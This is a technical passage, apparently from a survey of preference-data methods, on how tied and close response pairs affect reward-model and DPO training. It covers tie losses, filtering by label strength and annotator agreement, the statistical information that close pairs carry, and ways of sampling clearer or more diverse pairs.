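Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model with the same loss as DPO-RK. They report that models trained with this loss ordered held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and RewardBench more accurately than models trained with DPO, and did better on MT-Bench.

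They also report an improvement on data without ties, where the tie loss plays no part and the method is DPO with a fixed margin of $\alpha$. Some of its advantage must therefore come from the margin, although a fixed margin brought only a small gain in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments. To isolate what ties contribute, one would compare the method's results at 30% ties and at 0% ties, rather than comparing it with DPO.

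Equal GPT-4 scores are also a coarse test of whether two responses are equally good. Each overall score combines weighted ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the response expresses its confidence, so a helpful but slightly inaccurate response can tie with an accurate but less helpful one. People might disagree sharply about such a pair, but the tie loss would train the model as if nobody had a preference.

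Li and colleagues' data for 2026 models avoids some of this because their method has no score gap. They fine-tuned language models to read two worked solutions and write a short comparison that ends in one of four labels, including "equally good" and "equally bad". Qwen3-235B produced the training labels by judging each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the roughly 85% of pairs on which at least five verdicts matched. This filter keeps ties that the judge is consistent about and removes pairs on which it wavers between A and B. A half-win label would treat these two cases alike. But the filter measures only one judge's consistency, so a judge that always prefers tidier notation would pass. Ties made up only about a tenth of the labels, so the improvements they report in mathematics and in knowing when not to answer probably don't depend much on ties.

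### Testing a reward model on ties

Reward model accuracy, as defined so far, does not cover ties. A reward model almost always scores one response higher than the other, but a tied pair has no winner to check this against. Guo and colleagues left ties out of their test set of 1,500 pairs. When ties are left out, a reward model can have good accuracy and still be wildly overconfident about equally good responses, as the DPO model trained only on clear translations was.

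One remedy is to use a threshold to turn scores into predictions of A, B or tie, as Chen and colleagues did with their classifiers. The result depends on the threshold. The DPO model trained on clear pairs recognised 46.3% of ties under the Davidson rule and 33.1% under the Rao-Kupper rule.

RewardBench 2, a 2025 successor to RewardBench, has a ties subset of prompts with many equally valid answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Each prompt comes with several correct answers and several incorrect ones. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

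Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, "red", "blue" and "indigo", at 2.1, 1.9 and 0.8, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be perfect, because every correct answer scores above the wrong one. But the correct answers are spread over 1.3 points, while "indigo" leads "brown" by only 0.3. Reinforcement learning on these scores would push a language model from "indigo" to "red" much harder than from "brown" to "indigo". Comparing the spread with the lead also needs no threshold, because doubling every score leaves the comparison unchanged.

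The answers in this subset are tied because they are all clearly correct. Two long, competent answers about a wine stain are harder to test this way, because someone first has to establish that they are equally good. A developer could use pairs that several annotators independently called "both good" under a clear rule, and add a deliberately flawed answer to each prompt for comparison. Labels like those in the mathematics audit, where three people agreed on most of the pairs, would suit such a test.

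## Discarding close pairs and collecting clearer ones

Margins, weights and tie losses keep close pairs in the training data and change what the reward model learns from them. A developer can instead discard close pairs after labelling, or choose prompts and responses that produce fewer of them. Discarding pairs wastes labels that the developer has paid for, and choosing prompts and responses in advance changes which kinds of response the reward model is trained on.

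### Filtering by the strength of the label

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used only the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" for both the reward model and DPO, and discarded the rest because the responses were similar.

Meta's description of the rule doesn't include the share of pairs it removed or a comparison with training on all pairs. With the hypothetical mixes used earlier, the rule would keep 60% of an early batch and 30% of a late one. Each usable comparison would then cost twice as much, because the developer also pays annotators for the discarded ones.

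*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applied a stricter filter. Of the 821 judgements that passed its quality checks, 148 were ties and 673 named a winner. The researchers kept only the 291 (35% of the total) in which the participant had called one answer "much better", because participants had repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones in the retest. Their reward model predicted the winner in 72.8% of these pairs, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 when asked directly.

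*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't report a reward model trained on all 673 preferences, so the gain from the filter is unknown. The filter also applied to the test pairs, which raises accuracy by itself. Even among strong preferences, the reward model was right on 83.7% of the half it was most confident about, which implies about 62% on the other half.

### Filtering by agreement

With several labels on each pair, a developer can discard the pairs on which annotators disagree. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the filter from HelpSteer2-Preference to more than 40,000 new pairs. Each pair had three to five labels, which scored the strength of the annotator's preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. The filter takes the three closest labels and excludes the pair from the reward model's training data if they spread over more than two points or their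 average rounds to zero.

Under this rule, every pair that reaches the reward model has three labels favouring the same response. Three labels within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are a mix of 1s and −1s. Their average is then one third in either direction, which rounds to zero, so the pair is discarded.

The rule's strictness depends on how many people labelled the pair. With three labels, one dissenter is enough to remove the pair. With five, at least three will fall on the same side, so the rule can keep those three labels and drop two dissenting ones.

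Filters of this kind can remove a lot of data. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports that the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations at various stages. Kappa for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706, partly because the filtering removed labels that disagreed.

HelpSteer3 allows a rough comparison between strong and weak labels, though it doesn't include a comparison with unfiltered data. Labels clustered around "better" in one direction or the other in the English and coding parts, but around zero in the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, or because the multilingual prompts were easier. But the coding prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, and their labels were strong.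 The annotators' habits therefore seem to explain the difference better, and a filter like Meta's might keep a pair labelled by one company but discard the same pair labelled by the other.

The researchers trained one reward model on each part and then used each to train a 70-billion-parameter language model.

| | English and coding pairs | Multilingual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs collected | 32,413 | 8,063 |
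| Usual label | "Better" | Close to even |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response looks more polished | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Arena Hard score of the trained language model | 87.0 | 69.8 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench both test whether a reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The weakly labelled part produced the better reward model on RM-Bench but the worse one on JudgeBench. The language model trained using the weakly labelled part scored much lower on Arena Hard than the one trained using the other part, though it still improved on its starting score of 62.4. The two parts differ in language, annotators, prompts and size, so these results don't isolate the effect of label strength.

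The results cast doubt on whether strong labels protect against length bias. The English reward model chose a concise correct response over a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but over a wordy incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. The multilingual model's rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

### Estimating strength with reward models

Many datasets have only one label per pair and no rating of how strong the preference was. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* estimates the strength afterwards by training ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaging the ten score gaps for each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the response that the annotator had rejected, even though the reward models had been trained on that label.

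They then sorted the pairs by average gap, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. The next two, with gaps around zero, gave about 50% accuracy. The rest gave good models, though the tenth with the strongest preferences didn't give the best one. The model trained on it quickly reached zero loss by learning surface patterns.

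The 50% result is weaker evidence against close pairs than it seems. If every training pair has a gap near zero, a reward model can fit the data almost perfectly by giving all responses the same score, so training need not teach it anything else. When added to clearer pairs, the same data could still correct a reward model that overrates some feature, such as length. One could test this by training on the full dataset with and without the close pairs and comparing the results.

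*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* recommends flipping the labels of the lowest group instead of discarding the pairs. Supporting this, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on held-out data for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 lowest.

Flipping a label still means treating the reward models' shared opinion as the truth. A label that conflicts with the judgments of ten reward models and GPT-4 may be a slip, but it may also be an annotator's considered, if unusual, preference. On the original human labels, the ordinary loss was more accurate than the methods that flipped or softened labels, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise. The corrected methods were steadier on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 also judged the language models trained with these reward models, and found a clear improvement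 on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests.

### Filtering by agreement between criteria

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest gains, in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. Each of their labels marks which response is better on one criterion, such as truthfulness. They trained a small reward model for each criterion, with a correction for length, and checked each label against the models for the other criteria. A pair ranked high if the labelled winner also scored clearly higher on those criteria. They ran DPO on the highest-ranked pairs and compared the results with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

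| Training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Random 30% (UltraFeedback) or 50% (HelpSteer) | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Same share, chosen by a single reward model | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| Same share, chosen by agreement between criteria | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| All pairs, with a loss that discounts conflicting ones | 19.4% | 6.0% |

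Using 30% of UltraFeedback raised the win rate by almost six points. The length-corrected score also rose, from 21.1 to 26.1, so length doesn't explain the gain. The two-point gain on HelpSteer is less certain because the win rates are so low.

The random selection did almost as well as the full dataset, so most of the pairs added little. A developer with few comparisons can't count on losing so little by discarding pairs. Giving the conflicting pairs less weight, without removing any, also produced about three quarters of the gain on UltraFeedback, but only about a quarter on HelpSteer.

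Part of the benefit could come from removing bad labels, because a response that wins on one criterion may be worse overall. Nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs have this conflict. But when Zhang and colleagues relabelled every pair by its average rating across the criteria, which removes the conflicts, the win rate reached only 16.6%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing clear pairs.

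They also tried pairs from the middle of the ranking on data from Taobao Live, a shopping service. Against the starting model, training on the middle half of the pairs scored 1.37, compared with 1.32 for a random half, 1.53 for the highest-ranked half and 1.33 for all pairs. The middle pairs did no worse than a random half here, though they had done badly on the public data.

### What a close pair can teach

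The statistical argument against filtering is that picks on close pairs carry the most information about the quality gap. Each pick carries information $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing a given output, and this falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.10 at a gap of 2. A small change in the gap moves people's choices most when they are evenly split. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 moves the split from 50-50 to 62-38, while widening it from 3 to 3.5 moves it only from 95-5 to 97-3. The standard error of a gap estimated from $n$ picks is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so a developer needs 100 picks on an even pair to reach a standard error of 0.2, and 238 on a pair with a gap of 2.

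Close pairs are therefore the most informative about their own gap. But a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it needs to learn what makes responses better in general. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and friendliness, and that A exceeds B by $x$ on a feature. The information that a pick carries about the weight of that feature is

$$x^2\,p(1-p).$$

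If the two responses differ on only one feature, and its weight is 1, then the quality gap is $x$ itself.

| Quality gap | Information about the gap | Information about the feature's weight | Picks to estimate the gap to within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 238 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 553 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1,415 |

A comparison gives the most information about the weight when the gap is about 2.4, where 92% of annotators pick the better response. By this measure, clear pairs are the most useful, and a pair with no gap gives no information. One of the near-ties in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* is an example. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

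Other near-ties contain large differences that cancel out. Suppose one answer about the wine stain is more accurate by 2 and the other is friendlier by 2, and both features have a weight of 1. The gap is zero, but the pick carries 1.0 unit of information about how much more one feature matters than the other, more than any pair in the table. Pairs that differ only in accuracy can't provide this information, no matter how many are collected. A filter that removes close pairs discards both kinds of near-tie, so developers should want to know which kind their dataset contains.

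The argument also assumes that annotators choose for reasons the developer cares about. If they share a bias towards longer answers, collecting more picks only measures that bias more precisely. The reward model must also learn from many pairs together rather than fit each one separately. A large neural network can memorise the random winner of each near-tie, which may be why accuracy with the ordinary loss in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell.

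### What filtering does to the scores

Filters remove near-ties imperfectly because they act on the labels rather than the true gaps in quality. Suppose an annotator gives a strong label only when the difference she feels exceeds 1.1, a threshold at which she would give strong labels to half of all equally good pairs. The table shows the effect of keeping only her strong labels, and of keeping only pairs on which three annotators all agree.

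| True gap | Kept, strong labels only | Gap the reward model learns | Kept, three agree | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.75 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.5 | 41% | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.8 | 69% | 6 |

Half of the perfectly even pairs pass the first filter and a quarter pass the second, but their winners are random. The filters also exaggerate score gaps because they remove a larger share of the votes for the weaker output. If each of three annotators independently prefers A with probability $p$, the odds that a unanimous choice is A are $p^3/(1-p)^3$, so the learned score gap is three times the true one.

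As with margins, stretching the scores matters little if the developer uses only their order or rescales them. But the filter also amplifies the effect of any bias that annotators share. If two answers are equally good and every annotator favours the longer one by 0.5, the longer one wins 62% of single picks, 68% of strong picks and 82% of unanimous picks. This could contribute to the English reward model's sensitivity to length, though its annotators may have cared more about length.

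In return, the labels become more accurate. At a gap of 2, a single annotator picks the worse response 12% of the time, while three annotators unanimously pick it in only 0.2% of the pairs that are kept. At a gap of 0.25, the unanimous choice is still wrong in 32% of the kept pairs, and the developer has paid for more than 11 labels for each pair kept.

### Minority tastes and hard prompts

Keeping only unanimous pairs also makes the majority's taste look more widely shared than it is. If 70% of annotators always prefer a thorough answer and 30% a brief one, three randomly chosen annotators agree on 37% of such pairs. The brief answer gets 30% of the original labels but only 7% of those left after filtering. Removing every HelpSteer2 pair that Zhang and colleagues counted as divided in *Diverging Preferences* would discard about a quarter of the data, including many disputes about length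 and format.

Filtering can also change which prompts the data covers. Meta kept only the supervised training examples for code that earlier versions of Llama 3 had rated correct and well styled. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest examples until they passed the filter. Discarding close preference pairs could similarly remove prompts that every available model answers equally well or equally badly.

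A third concern is that the reward model may later have to choose between answers closer in quality than those it was trained on. For Llama 3, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, usually from its best recent model, and used the reward model to pick one. Those answers are often close in quality, but the reward model was trained only on pairs that annotators found clearly different. Its training carries over to close pairs if a slightly better answer differs from its rival in the same ways as a much better one, only less, but not if large differences in quality come from plain errors and small ones from judgement or depth.

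### When to filter

Discarding close pairs makes sense if most of them are near-copies or carelessly labeled, if the developer has more pairs than the reward model can learn from, and if only the order of the scores matters. The UltraFeedback experiment fits this description because it had redundant pairs, labels on single criteria, and a small model whose answers still differed a good deal in quality. Keeping close pairs makes more sense when experts have judged responses that differ in substance, when labels are scarce, or when the reward model will rank the answers of one strong model, as is increasingly the case for developers working with the best models.

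A developer could settle whether filtering helps by collecting a fixed number of labels, then training one reward model on all of them and another on those left after filtering. Both should be tested on fresh, unfiltered pairs from the newest language model, with several labels per pair. Most of the studies above instead compare datasets or score language models with AI judges, whose biases can favour one side.

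A developer can also filter less strictly. If two of three annotators prefer A, a unanimity rule would drop the pair, but training on all three labels keeps it with a target of 67% for A. The loss that gave less weight to conflicting pairs in UltraFeedback is another compromise.

### Sampling responses that are further apart

The easiest way to get clearer pairs is to sample the two responses from different models, as Meta did for Llama 2. For Llama 3, the two models could also differ in their training data and methods, and some specialized in areas such as code.

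Pairing answers from different models can usefully reduce the number of near-ties, but many remain. Suppose the quality of one model's answers to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 0.7. Two answers from that model then differ by less than 0.5 in 39% of pairs. If each model's skill at a given prompt also varies with a standard deviation of 0.7, two answers from different models differ by less than 0.5 in 28% of pairs. The advantage shrinks as the models become more alike. If one model is usually better, the reward model may also learn to recognise that model's style.

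A language model can also screen candidate pairs. For each participant, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used one to rank 100 pairs by how substantially the answers differed and how well the participant's notes supported the differences, and kept the best 15. Even so, participants had a strong preference in only about a third of their judgements, which suggests that answers can differ substantially in content without a wide quality gap for the reader.

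Meta also made the prompts harder as Llama 3 improved, and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. Users of chatbot arenas vote for ties more often on the easiest questions, so harder prompts should lead to fewer near-ties, though they may also make the answers harder to judge.

### Choosing prompts that separate models

A developer can also choose prompts by looking at the responses before anyone labels them. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* as a way to compare finished models. They sampled 100 prompts from each of several datasets and collected answers from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. When a prompt asked for a sentence containing "kitchen", "sit" and "table", one model wrote "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and another wrote "The kitchen sits at the table."

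Their method compares how confident the two models were. Each model gives a probability to every token in its own answer. Boubdir and colleagues scaled the two lists of probabilities to sum to 1 and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p^A_i \log\frac{p^A_i}{p^B_i}.$$

They then ranked the prompts from largest to smallest divergence. Up to ten people judged each pair, and the researchers counted a tie when the averaged votes were nearly even. Ties were up to 54% less common among the top 20% of prompts than in a random order. If 30% of random comparisons tied, a 54% reduction would lower the rate to about 14%.

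The measure takes almost no compute, but it doesn't account for what the answers mean, so it can miss pairs where both answers are confident and one is wrong. Some of the models also struggled with whole datasets, which made clear differences easier to find than they would be among current models. The study measured how quickly one can rank models, not whether the selected pairs train a better reward model. For training, the top 20% of prompts may not represent what users ask.

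### Edited responses

Llama 3's annotators could also improve the response they had chosen by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback to revise it. This produced rankings of three responses, and therefore three pairs each, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

A chosen response and its edited version make a useful pair because they differ in only a few, deliberate ways. If an annotator removes the one sentence that recommends a product harmful to cotton, the reward model can learn that this sentence was the problem. The label is also reliable in one sense, because the annotator wanted the change she made.

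However, she is judging her own work, and nobody else has to agree. Suppose the average annotator would find an edit better by 0.5. A second person would then prefer the edited version 62% of the time, but it is always labeled the winner. If all such edits win, there are no opposing labels to keep the gap at 0.5, and the ranking loss keeps pushing the scores apart. An annotator who always adds a summary would teach the reward model that summaries are far better than people find them. Having a second person compare a sample of edited and unedited responses would reveal this.

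### Pairs with a planned quality gap

A developer can skip the annotator when it knows in advance which response is probably better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference between two responses can improve a model even when both are worse than what the model already writes.

Geng and colleagues' main experiment starts from Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its preference data used 271,000 prompts, answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, without anyone judging the pairs. DPO on these pairs matched the original recipe on a suite of 11 benchmarks.

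In a smaller test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training and 64.3 after. Reversing the preferences gave 63.2, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers without comparisons gave 62.7. These differences are small, but their directions fit the hypothesis.

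They report that the chosen response only had to be about as good as the starting model's own, or not much worse. Once it was, the size of the quality gap between the two responses mattered most. This weakens the objection that clear pairs from older models are useless for newer ones, at least for DPO measured on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's experiment with mixed data suggests the opposite for reward models, because adding comparisons from better models produced a language model that crowdworkers preferred.

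A model trained on pairs with a planned quality gap also learns everything else that consistently separates the two responses. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold section headings, which a 3-billion-parameter model used 5.9 times per answer.

| Training pairs for DPO | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three headings preferred over two | 81.1 |
| Three headings on both sides | 6.1 |
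| Two headings preferred over three | 1.1 |

When both responses in a pair had the same number of headings, training hardly changed the model. When the preferred response always had one more heading, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the researchers' hypothesis, as they argue, but it also shows how much a one-sided preference can change a model. If the larger model's answers are usually longer, DPO on such pairs could make the trained model's answers longer in the same way. Human labels would partly prevent this, because some people would choose the shorter answer.

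### Responses that differ in kind

Responses can differ usefully in ways other than quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that training methods struggle to learn people's varied preferences from existing datasets because the candidate responses are too alike. If both answers are thorough, a person who prefers brief ones can't express that preference by choosing between them.

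The Community Alignment paper uses negatively correlated sampling, a prompting strategy that makes candidate responses differ from one another more than independent samples would. For the first turn of each conversation in its dataset, the model produced three responses this way, and a fourth was an ordinary response from Llama. The paper reports that the responses cover a significantly wider range of values.

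Suppose a model writes a thorough answer 80% of the time and a brief one 20% of the time. Only 32% of independently sampled pairs will contain one of each. If the developer makes sure that every pair does, they can learn which length people prefer from about three times as many pairs.

Pairs whose responses differ in kind, such as a brief answer and a thorough one, can look like the worst in a batch. If annotators split evenly between the two answers, they agree no more often than if they were all unsure. A rule that keeps only unanimous labels from three people would discard three quarters of these pairs and label the rest with whichever preference the three happened to share. A developer who collects such pairs therefore has to store the annotators' identities and disagreements with the labels, or the extra variety is lost before training begins.
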